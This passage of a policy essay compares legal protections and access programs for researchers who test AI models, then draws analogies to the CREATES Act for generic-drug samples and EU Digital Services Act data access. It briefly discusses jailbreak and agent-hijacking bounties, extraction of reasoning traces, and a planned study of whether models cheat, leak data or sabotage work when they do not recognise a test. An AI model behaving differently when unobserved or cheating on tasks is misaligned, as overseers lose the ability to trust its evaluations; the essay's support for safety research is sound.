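In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Any legal protection these companies offered researchers mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users much explanation for blocked prompts, and only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in any detail how they enforced their rules. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

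The proposal had some effect. OpenAI widened its safe harbor after reading an early draft. After publication, Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects such as biological weapons. Companies' later policies still differ widely.

| Company and date | Legal promise | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No legal action over good-faith security research, with Anthropic alone judging good faith | Out of scope, though Anthropic invites reports by email |
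| OpenAI, February 2025 | Covers security research, "model issues research" and some academic safety research | Partly covered, with unclear limits |
| Google, February 2025 | Covers security research | Not covered |
| Meta, February 2025 | Covers security research, with Meta alone judging good faith | Not covered |
| Cohere, February 2025 | No explicit promise | Allowed if the tester discloses the results |

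Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 protects people who test its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its scope. The company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. A team studying how Claude behaves when it recognises a test therefore has no clear protection under either policy.

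Researchers who qualify under the May policy must not tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic says it fully supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. But the policy sets no deadline, whereas the 2024 draft provided for a period agreed beforehand.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws. For example, it accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on specific dangers and invites researchers to apply. Other flaws may qualify if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A finding that a model cheats less when told about the test would probably not meet that standard.

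OpenAI also treats outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning as a flaw to report. The university team needs full reasoning traces, but if it found a way to extract them, OpenAI would treat that method as a flaw to fix.

### HackerOne's standard wording

HackerOne had supported the copyright petition. Cohen, writing for the company in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, warned that the Librarian's ruling still sometimes left researchers in a legal grey area. HackerOne then turned to persuading companies directly, and in January 2026 it published a standard AI safe harbor that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026).

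HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers good-faith testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", wording broad enough to include bias, harmful outputs and evaluation awareness. A company that adopts it exempts the research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical measures. If a third party sues, the company will confirm on request that the work was done in good faith. A researcher who withholds findings for payment, takes sensitive data or copies a model to build a competitor may lose the protection.

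The statement resembles the legal safe harbor of 2024 but contains no express promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that a company cannot ban someone for breaking terms it has waived. That argument fails if the company's contract lets it close accounts for any reason. The protection covers only research reported to the company while its program is active.

In *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Neither rule appears in the statement that companies adopt.

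HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research applies only if a customer opts in, while its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, uses its own narrower wording in its May 2026 policy.

### Access programs run by companies

Companies also help some researchers directly. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits, which they can use on any of its public models for a year. OpenAI reviews applications every three months. Recipients must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, but safety researchers who think it has wrongly suspended them can appeal through its help centre.

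For the university team, $1,000 would pay for the 60 runs of the smaller experiment in the first section if each run cost less than about $17. It would pay for the roughly 4,800 runs of the larger one only if each cost less than about 21 cents. Anthropic has a similar program for safety and alignment research, which also provides free credits but no access to unreleased or experimental models.

Other programs relax the safeguards for approved users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* includes an invitation-only scheme that gives security teams more capable or permissive models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions comparable programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These programs come closest to offering the unfiltered model the team wants, but the companies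 set them up for people who use a model to defend networks or study biology, so researchers who study the model itself may not qualify.

Companies can also give outsiders early access when it suits them. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited participants to attack safety filters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it deployed them, with rewards of up to $25,000. Anthropic chose the question to be tested, which was whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak for weapons-related topics.

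One objection to all these programs is that the company chooses who studies it. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved an applicant's chances of being chosen. This is weak evidence of actual favouritism, because it came from informal conversations with what they acknowledged was an imperfect sample. But the impression alone gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

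### What the university team would gain

A technical safe harbor falls between a liability exemption and an access duty. It requires the company to keep serving the research team, but it gives the team no claim to more access than the public has. In Hohfeld's terms, it works somewhat like an immunity, because it limits the company's power to end that access.

These promises are still useful to the team. To find out whether a model behaves worse when it does not recognise a test, the researchers have to put it in situations where it could cheat, leak data or sabotage the work. Thousands of such runs can trigger an automated misuse monitor. If both safe harbors fully applied, the team could finish the study without losing its account and publish without fear of a lawsuit from the developer.

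The team could be reasonably sure of keeping the account it needs, but whether it could run a high volume of queries would depend on the wording of the technical safe harbor. Stanford HAI wants the safe harbor to cover rate limits, but the 2024 draft mentions only penalties on accounts. In either case, the team would have to pay for its queries or win a grant.

The team's other five needs, including an unfiltered model and access before release, remain unmet. A jailbreak is a poor substitute for an unfiltered model in this experiment because it changes the prompt whose effect the team wants to measure.

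### Prosecutors and computer-misuse law

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but in May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy fits an AI researcher who finds that a chatbot leaks other users' data, which is plainly a security flaw. It fits less easily when a researcher finds that a model ranks identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop, for its article *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the Department for guidance on AI but had not received it by then.

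The Department also stated that violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough, by itself, for federal charges. This is more reassuring for research on bias because it applies whatever the researcher is studying. But the policy is an instruction to prosecutors that a later administration can withdraw. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs, and it doesn't protect researchers from other laws, such as those against producing certain images.

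The Supreme Court had already narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant who was entitled to use a licence-plate database for his work searched it in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because that offence covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, and the database was open to him.

The decision probably protects most black-box research, whether on bias or security. A user with a valid account who asks for a harmful answer is using a part of the system the company has opened to them, even if the company's rules forbid that purpose. However, the Court did not decide whether a contract or policy can put part of a computer off limits without a technical barrier. A researcher who returns after being banned is also in a weaker position than one who was never banned. In *Facebook v.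 Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop.

The Act punishes access without authorization, so a company that declares the research authorized removes much of the basis for a prosecution, as well as for its own claim. The 2024 draft and HackerOne's statement both include this declaration. Anthropic's May 2026 safe harbor promises only that the company will not pursue legal action.

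### Other limits of a promise

According to HackerOne's statement, a company cannot authorise research on somebody else's system. Researchers who study a model through another firm's product may therefore need permission from both companies. A company's promise also does not bind the government. In June 2026, the Trump administration clashed with Anthropic over the release of its first publicly available Mythos-class model. Anthropic had asked an experienced security researcher to help assess Amazon's concerns about its models, and the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the dispute had raised the broader question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

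Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic reserves the right to replace its bug bounty policy at any time, although the old version continues to apply to flaws that researchers have already reported. A team that is halfway through a year-long study and has reported nothing yet would have to finish under the new terms.

### Whether this is enough

There is a good case for going no further than safe harbors. A company can adopt one easily and without exposing its weights. In the version where conduct is judged afterwards, researchers choose their own questions and need no one's approval. The protection could cover thousands of people, including those with no contacts at the company, and it applies to the models the public uses.

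Some supporters overstate how safe these promises would be. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that testing creates no additional safety risk because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That may be true of many flaws, but not of all. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 rates them partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools and how easily an attacker can obtain them. By that measure, publishing a jailbreak of a very capable model can do harm that keeping it private for a time would avoid. This supports a delay before publication and gives companies a legitimate reason to keep some control over accounts, though not to be the only judge of good faith.

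Critics of a voluntary approach doubt that companies will go far enough. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI, and to widen a Defense Department bug bounty to cover unsafe model behaviour. By 2025, Stanford HAI was recommending that policymakers mandate safe harbors if companies did not adopt them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes a clause against retaliation. Unlike a company's promise, a statute could bind prosecutors and would remain in force if a company revised its website.

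Longpre and a larger group of researchers argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that permission to find a flaw does little good if nobody has a proper process for receiving the report. They proposed standard report forms and rules of engagement, disclosure programs that cover a wide range of flaws and legally protect researchers, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. HackerOne lists the paper among the sources for its AI safe harbor.

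There is a strong case for sharing findings because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Researchers may not know whom to tell, and Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. A common reporting system would help the university team if it found the same change in behaviour in models from several developers. The team would still have to find that change from outputs alone, because none of these proposals requires developers to show the team a model's activations.

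## Generic drugs: a testing exemption that needed a right to samples

In 1984 Congress allowed makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, to test patented drugs without infringing the patents, but it didn't give them a right to obtain the drugs. Some brand-name companies refused to sell to generic makers, so in 2019 Congress passed another law requiring them to sell.

### The exemption of 1984

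The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a generic drug before a company can sell it. The company usually has to show that its version is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that it delivers the same drug to the body at the same rate and to the same extent. To make that comparison, the company needs samples of the original. *FDA Begins Naming Firms Accused of Stalling Generic Competitors*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports the FDA's estimate that a company usually needs 1,500 to 5,000 units.

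A patent owner can normally stop others from using the invention, and in 1984 a federal appeals court held in *Roche v. Bolar* that this right covered tests for FDA approval. Under that ruling, generic makers would have had to wait for the patent to expire before testing. According to a House report quoted in Fish & Richardson's *Safe Harbor Overview* (2016), this would have kept generics off the market for about two more years.

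Congress overturned the decision later that year with the Hatch-Waxman Act. Under section 271(e)(1) of the patent statute, nobody infringes a patent by making, using or selling an invention "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" under federal drug law. In 2005, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption protects even early laboratory studies, as long as the researcher has a reasonable basis to believe that the compound could end up in an FDA submission and that the experiments will produce relevant information.

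In Hohfeld's terms, generic makers gained a privilege to test but no claim-right to a sample. For most drugs they did not need that right, because they could buy the pills from a wholesaler.

### How brand companies withheld samples

Wholesalers do not stock every drug. Coleman explains in *Overview*, a set of slides for the FDA, that a brand company may restrict distribution voluntarily or because the FDA requires it. For some dangerous drugs, the FDA approves a safety programme that controls how patients get them. Some brand companies reportedly argued that these programmes prohibited them from selling to generic makers, or that they had no obligation to sell anyway. Others set conditions that generic makers called impossible to meet, or wrote contracts that limited what wholesalers could sell to competitors.

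Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, an old antiparasitic drug, from $13.50 to $750 a pill. A Senate committee found internal documents showing that Turing had restricted distribution to protect the increase from competition. *Limited Distribution Networks Stifle Competition in the Generic and Biosimilar Drug Industries* reports that Turing's director of patient access said he would have turned down a generic maker that tried to buy the drug.

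Safety was a more serious argument in the dispute between Mylan, a generic maker, and Celgene. Celgene sold Thalomid, its brand of thalidomide, which treats a blood cancer and complications of leprosy but causes severe birth defects. It also sold Revlimid, a related cancer drug, and both drugs had strict safety programmes. In *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey set out the history as Mylan alleged it.

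Mylan started work on generic thalidomide in September 2003 and found that wholesalers could not supply it. Mylan asked Celgene for samples through an intermediary in October 2004, and again seven months later. Celgene replied that it did not sell through intermediaries. When Mylan asked directly, Celgene said it needed the FDA's agreement. In September 2007 the FDA told Mylan that its plans for handling the drug safely were acceptable. Celgene did not cause all of this delay, since Mylan first wrote to the FDA in January 2006 and took until May 2007 to submit the detailed plans.

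Even after the FDA's answer, Celgene wrote in January 2008 that its concerns were "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight" and asked for ten categories of information, including Mylan's insurance and its record of complying with FDA rules. The companies negotiated a confidentiality agreement and then, in April 2009, agreed on an indemnity under which Mylan would cover any liability Celgene incurred from the studies. In June Celgene asked for more material about insurance, and Mylan gave up on Thalomid.

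Mylan had a similar experience with Revlimid. In March 2014, after the FDA had endorsed its safety plans, Mylan sent Celgene a signed indemnity and a deadline. Celgene asked for eight more categories of information, and Mylan sued that year.

The 1984 exemption was a defense against patent claims, so it did not help Mylan, which had to argue in court that Celgene was illegally maintaining a monopoly. American antitrust law generally does not require a company to deal with its competitors, but there are narrow exceptions. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival, apparently giving up income to weaken the rival.

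Mylan had never bought anything from Celgene, and Celgene argued that without earlier dealings there could be no duty to deal. Judge Esther Salas disagreed, because earlier dealings were only one kind of evidence that a company was sacrificing profit to exclude a rival. Mylan had alleged that Celgene sold the drugs to research organisations but not to Mylan, and that it had no legitimate business reason for the difference. These allegations were enough for the monopoly claim to proceed, but not for a separate claim that Celgene had conspired with its distributors.

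Salas later indicated at a hearing that Celgene could probably be liable for its conduct after the FDA approved Mylan's testing plans, but not for its earlier conduct, according to *Partial Win Likely For Celgene In Mylan Antitrust Suit* (Wichert, 2017). In 2018 she found that the facts were disputed and refused to decide the case without a trial, as Saiber (2018), one of Mylan's law firms, announced.

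The trial never took place. Celgene agreed to pay Mylan $62 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). Nearly 15 years after Mylan's first request, no court had decided whether Celgene had to sell it samples.

The Heritage Foundation, in *How We Can Lower Drug Costs and Protect Free Markets*, supported a new law partly because antitrust suits of this kind were slow, expensive and unlikely to succeed. In a later case that supports this view, the New Jersey court in June 2024 dismissed a suit by purchasers of Thalomid and Revlimid, including their refusal-to-deal claim. Sanofi cited that decision against Mylan in another dispute, in its *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

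Celgene's patents, which ran to 2027, also kept generic Revlimid off the market. Fortune's *Celgene settles U.S. patent litigation for Revlimid* (2015) reported that a settlement would let another company, Natco, sell unlimited quantities of a generic only from January 2026. Even if Celgene had promptly sold samples to Mylan, the patents would still have been a barrier.

### The FDA's list of complaints

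In 2018 the FDA published a list of 52 drugs that generic makers said they could not obtain. It had received more than 150 requests for help, according to GaBI Online's *FDA publishes list of companies that block generics*. Only about half of the drugs were under the strict kind of safety programme, as Mondaq's *USFDA publishes a list of drug makers who are delaying generic competition* noted, so the FDA's own rules could not explain the whole problem.

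The list is weaker evidence of misconduct. The FDA had not investigated or confirmed the complaints, according to HealthLeaders' *FDA Names and Shames Drug Makers Accused of Impeding Generics*. RAPS's *Pfizer and J&J Take Issue With FDA's List of Companies* reported that Pfizer, which had products on the list, objected that the list might mislead readers. The complaints show that generic makers had trouble getting samples of many products, but not how often the brand company lacked a good reason for withholding them.

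Some opponents of reform thought the reasons were usually good. *Don't sell out safety*, a study of the safety programmes, argued that attacks on them relied on inaccurate information and put patients at unjustified risk. Any workable law had to address the risk to patients, because thalidomide could hurt someone if a generic maker handled it carelessly.

### How the CREATES Act works

Congress passed the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act in December 2019. Under the act, which is in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, anyone trying to develop a generic drug can sue a brand company that will not sell them enough of the original for testing. The act also covers developers of biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines) and of some modified versions of existing drugs.

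To get Thalomid under this law, Mylan would have had to start at the FDA, because the drug has a strict safety programme. For tests on people, Mylan would have had to show that its study would protect them about as well as the programme protects patients. The FDA must authorise an adequate request within 120 days. It also confirms in writing that the sale will not violate the safety programme, so the brand company cannot use the programme as a reason to refuse. If the FDA rejects a request, a new one starts another 120 days. Companies seeking drugs without a strict safety programme skip this stage.

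Mylan would then have sent a written request to a named officer of Celgene by certified or registered mail, giving a contact person and a delivery address. The Act defines "sufficient quantities" as the amount the developer determines will let it do the tests and meet the FDA's requirements. Most drugs in short supply are exempt.

The request starts these deadlines:

| Step | Ordinary drug | Drug with a strict safety programme |
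|---|---|---|
| Brand company makes an offer, if it wants to rely on that offer as a defence | Within 14 days of the request | Within 20 days of the request |
| Developer accepts | Within 7 days of the offer | Within 10 days of the offer |
| Brand company delivers | Within 31 days of the request | Within 31 days of the request or of receiving the FDA's authorisation, whichever is later |

The company must sell on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms". The price must be nondiscriminatory and no higher than the current wholesale list price, delivery must meet the deadline, and the company may not add other conditions. The ban on other conditions would have stopped Celgene from making the sale depend on answers to its repeated requests for information.

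If the samples do not arrive, the developer can sue in federal court. It has to show that it made a proper request, obtained any necessary FDA authorisation and has still not obtained enough of the drug on those terms. If it wins, the court must order the company to supply the drug without delay and to pay the developer's reasonable legal costs. The court can issue the supply order before deciding how much the company must pay, so a dispute over penalties need not delay the tests.

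If the company delayed without a legitimate business justification or disobeyed the order, the court must also award a sum large enough to deter it. The maximum is the company's revenue from the drug between the day delivery was due and the day the developer got enough of it. For a drug that earns $1 billion a year, a six-month delay could cost the company up to $500 million, so it has little reason to stall.

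The brand company has three defences:

- Neither the company nor its distributors were making or marketing the drug, and none of them had stock to sell.
- The developer could have bought enough on the required terms from distributors whom the company had not restricted.
- The company made a proper offer in time and the developer did not accept it.

Safety concerns are not a defense for withholding samples, because the FDA has already addressed safety for the most dangerous drugs. A company with a legitimate business justification can avoid the penalty for delay, but it must still supply the samples.

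In return, the company is not liable for harm caused by the developer's failure to follow adequate safeguards in transporting, handling, using or disposing of the samples. The indemnity that Mylan and Celgene spent eight months negotiating had much the same purpose.

### What happened after 2019

Few companies have gone to court. In *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, Cox (2024) counted two cases that cited the Act, and neither got past the opening stage. Cox is a lawyer who considers the Act unfair to brand companies.

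The generic drug maker Teva brought the earlier case in July 2021 over Galafold, a treatment for the rare genetic disorder Fabry disease. Teva said Amicus Therapeutics had delivered two packs more than six months late and then refused a further request, according to FDAnews' *Teva Sues Amicus for Refusing to Share Galafold Supplies*. Teva dropped the suit after Amicus agreed to supply the quantities it wanted, Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* reported.

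The samples helped Teva finish its tests, and by November 2022 it had applied for approval of its generic. Amicus Therapeutics' *Complaint* (2022) accused Teva of infringing several patents. The companies settled in 2024, and BioPharma Boardroom's *Amicus Therapeutics and Teva Pharmaceuticals Reach License Agreement on GALAFOLD®* (2024) reports that Teva may have to wait until 2037 to sell the drug in the United States, so patients may wait years for a cheaper version.

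In the other case, the brand company sued first. In January 2024, Eisai asked a court to declare that it did not have to supply NewLife Medicals with Leqembi, a biological medicine. According to Mondaq's *Creating Controversy*, Eisai alleged that NewLife was not developing its own product and meant to pass the samples to others, some of them abroad. Eisai withdrew the case after the companies talked, so the court did not decide how far a seller may question a buyer's purpose.

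Figures on actual use are scarce. By about September 2022 the FDA had issued 60 authorisations for drugs with strict safety programmes and refused two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. Developers were therefore using the process, and the FDA usually found their safety plans adequate, but these figures don't show how many developers received samples or whether they would have got them anyway.

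Generic makers have said that companies have almost or entirely stopped withholding samples, and they credit the mere existence of the Act. Cox, though a critic, accepts that it has largely succeeded in preventing bad behaviour. But he also suggests that companies may be giving in to unjustified requests because they fear the penalties. He points out that almost no information is available about how many requests developers make, how much they ask for or how long they wait. Without that information, the lack of lawsuits could mean either that the Act is preventing bad behaviour or that companies are giving in to unjustified requests.

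The savings usually quoted for the Act are forecasts. In *Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples Act of 2018* (2018), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier Senate bill would reduce federal deficits by $3.9 billion over ten years. It expected the affected generics to arrive one to two years sooner on average, and spending on each of those drugs to fall by about half during that time. It attributed $3.1 billion of the savings in federal health programmes to the right to sue. It also expected heavy penalties to make most companies sell samples without a lawsuit, which is consistent with how few suits have been filed since. *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) gives the same total for a House bill.

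Supporters of reform often had a much larger number in mind. A study sponsored by the generic drug industry estimated that misused distribution restrictions cost $5.4 billion a year, including $1.8 billion to the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)*. The budget office's forecast works out to about $0.4 billion a year. The two estimates measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be careful with claims about what the Act has saved.

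### How far the comparison with AI goes

If a developer only promises not to sue, the university team is in roughly the same position as Mylan under the 1984 exemption, protected from a lawsuit over its testing but with no right to the access it needs. Like Celgene, the developer can refuse access for a safety reason that is partly sound and also serves its business interests.

The CREATES Act would be a bad model for a right to take weights away. A generic maker uses up its samples in testing, and it still has to learn to manufacture the drug, win approval and wait for the patents to expire or defeat them in court. Weights are already the finished product, and anyone who holds them can copy them perfectly. In many cases where it would be unsafe to require a developer to hand over the weights, it could still safely be required to let the team run supervised experiments.

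Supervised access is harder to write into law than a sale. A court can easily check whether a parcel arrived within 31 days, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a developer had provided working tools, enough computing time and prompt answers to technical questions. The price is also less obvious. For ordinary queries, a law could require the developer to charge researchers no more than other customers, much as the Act does for drugs, but an unfiltered model or a record of its activations has no list price.

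Researchers would probably also struggle to enforce a right to sue. Teva could afford to sue because it hoped to sell a drug, and brand companies knew that. A university team usually depends on a grant and has a paper to finish. It would recover its legal costs only if it won, and by then it might have lost interest in the model. The right would help researchers more if a regulator or a well-funded organisation could enforce it for them.

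Eligibility would also be harder to define. The CREATES Act covers people who intend to apply for approval of a product, and even then Eisai and NewLife disagreed about whether NewLife qualified. AI safety research does not normally end in an application to a regulator, so a law would need another way to distinguish researchers from competitors who want easy access to the model. That probably means asking someone other than the developer to vouch for the team.

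An AI law could still borrow several parts of the Act. Celgene kept raising objections after the FDA had accepted Mylan's safety plans, and the Act prevents this by giving the regulator the decision, setting a deadline and forbidding further conditions. An AI law could do the same for a research team's security plan. It could also protect the developer from liability for a researcher's carelessness, which would remove one legitimate reason to refuse access. A leak would be just as harmful, so the regulator would still have to judge the plan strictly.

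The deadlines would need to be much shorter for AI research. Authorisation and delivery under the Act can take 151 days even if nobody is late. That is a great improvement on Mylan's experience, and the drug will not have changed in the meantime. But an AI developer may have replaced its model by then, and a team that wanted to test it before release would be too late.

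## Researcher access to platform data under the EU Digital Services Act

In August 2021 Facebook (now Meta) closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. The team's browser extension, Ad Observer, copied the advertisements Facebook showed to volunteers who had installed it, so that the researchers could study how advertisers targeted people. Facebook said the extension broke its terms and put users' privacy at risk. It also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official there replied that the settlement did not rule out good-faith research. Facebook closed the accounts without suing, so a defence to a lawsuit would not have restored them.

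Platforms were closing tools they had once offered researchers voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, recalls that in 2023 Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, an interface that lets programs request data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. By then the European Union had made access a legal duty. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40, the most developed researcher-access duty in digital law, requires them to give data to researchers they have not chosen.

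### Two routes

Article 40 gives researchers one route to companies' non-public data and another to public data that few can collect in bulk. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article in full.

| | Vetted route, Article 40(4) | Public-data route, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Internal records, such as viewing histories or test results | Visible material, such as posts and their likes |
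| Who can apply | Researchers at universities and other research organisations | Researchers more widely, including those at non-profits |
| Who handles the application | A national regulator | The company |
| In use since | October 2025 | 2023 |

On both routes, research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. Vetted researchers may also study whether a company's measures against those risks work.

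In Hohfeld's terms, the public-data route gives a qualifying researcher a claim-right directly against the company. Under the vetted route, a researcher who meets the conditions has a claim on the regulator, which must then send the company a formal request, and only that request creates the company's duty.

### From application to data

A team at a Spanish university might want to know whether TikTok recommends videos about extreme dieting to teenagers. According to TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access*, the company accepts no direct applications. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on applications. For TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team can apply in Spain, but the Spanish coordinator only makes a first assessment and passes the file to Ireland.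 Because so many technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, its regulator is responsible for 17 of the 28 services on the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026.

The team has to show that it

- belongs to a research organisation,
- is independent of commercial interests,
- has disclosed who funds the work,
- can keep the data secure and protect personal information,
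- needs this data, for this length of time, to study a systemic risk or a measure against one, and
- will publish its results free of charge.

Approval covers one project. It does not make anyone a vetted researcher for life.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the rest of the procedure. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" that specifies the date and method of access. The regulator weighs privacy, security and trade secrets to decide whether TikTok transfers the data to the team or the team works inside a secure computing environment that the data never leaves. The operator of a secure environment has to log access and provide enough computing power for the research.

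The delegated act's examples of data that researchers can request go well beyond what platforms' public interfaces have usually offered. They include what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices and archives of moderated content. Researchers can also ask for the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares what happens. The Spanish team would probably want some of this data.

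TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the purpose of the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify a more secure method of access but are not automatically a ground for refusal.

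If TikTok still disagrees, it has five working days to request mediation, which it must pay for. The regulator can decline to take part. If the regulator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the talks can last up to 40 more. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. TikTok can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, suggests that a company may need to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which have short deadlines, if it thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data.

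If everyone used the full time allowed, about 33 weeks would pass between the team's application and the end of mediation, excluding public holidays and extensions. A researcher whose application is refused has fewer procedural rights than a dissatisfied company. The regulator must explain the refusal, but the delegated act does not let the researcher start mediation, so any appeal depends on national law.

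Once the team has access, its position is much stronger than that of the New York researchers. TikTok may not restrict standard analytical tools or impose its own rules on storing the data unless the reasoned request includes them. It also cannot end the access because it dislikes the findings. Only the regulator can end it, after an investigation in which the team can respond. These protections are close to the immunity that the university team in the first section lacked, although Article 40 contains no general protection against lawsuits.

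### Almost a year without an approval

The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Decisions were due within 80 working days, so the first were due in late February 2026. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants at about the same time, according to MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026), so the earliest applicants had to apply without it.

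By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). He said the process was improving as guidance and support from other researchers developed. The day before that article appeared, the Commission and several coordinators met the companies to help launch the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026).

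Four months later, there was still no approval. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a keynote on 16 September by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to this account, coordinators question researchers over several rounds before considering approval. A study that compares platforms needs a separate application for each. Applicants must write a data management plan and a data protection assessment, and meet international standards for information security.

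Researchers also have to guess what to ask for. The delegated act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found the catalogues superficial so far. The act lets applicants request data that no catalogue mentions, but this is of limited use if they don't know the data exists. Annabell (2026) notes in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell argues that companies exploit this gap by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymised sets of numbers, which suit some disciplines much better than others.

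Some applicants have been refused. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described their own refusal in March, in *If at first you don't succeed*, so that others in the first wave would know what to expect. Weller was more positive about the legal route than the record might suggest. He argued that researchers should value it, however cumbersome, and that scholars of search engines should feel entitled to use it, but that it will have to be combined with other ways of collecting data.

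The vetted route was meant to give researchers internal data, but it provided none for ten months. One year is too little to judge it for good, since regulators were handling an unfamiliar kind of application, and both they and the researchers may get faster. Even on schedule, though, the route is slow for studying a service that changes every few weeks.

### The fine on X

The public-data route has a longer history, and a researcher's chances of getting access depend heavily on the company. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin runs a tracker where researchers report the outcomes of their applications. According to another post by Bruns, the tracker shows that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report, but that would not easily explain such a wide gap between two companies under the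 same rule.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million after an investigation that began in December 2023. EU Reporter calls this the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

On the third breach, the Commission found that X applied restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews of applications, set tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting data independently. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision means that other companies may not use prices to restrict research, reject applicants for their affiliation or location, or forbid scraping (automated copying from a website) in their terms of service. The Commission also rejected X's narrow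 reading of "systemic risk".

The point about scraping matters most for the comparison with liability exemptions because, under the Digital Services Act, a regulator treated a contractual ban on research as a breach of the law. By contrast, the Librarian of Congress could not waive a platform's terms of service, and the safe harbors in the third section depend on a company's goodwill.

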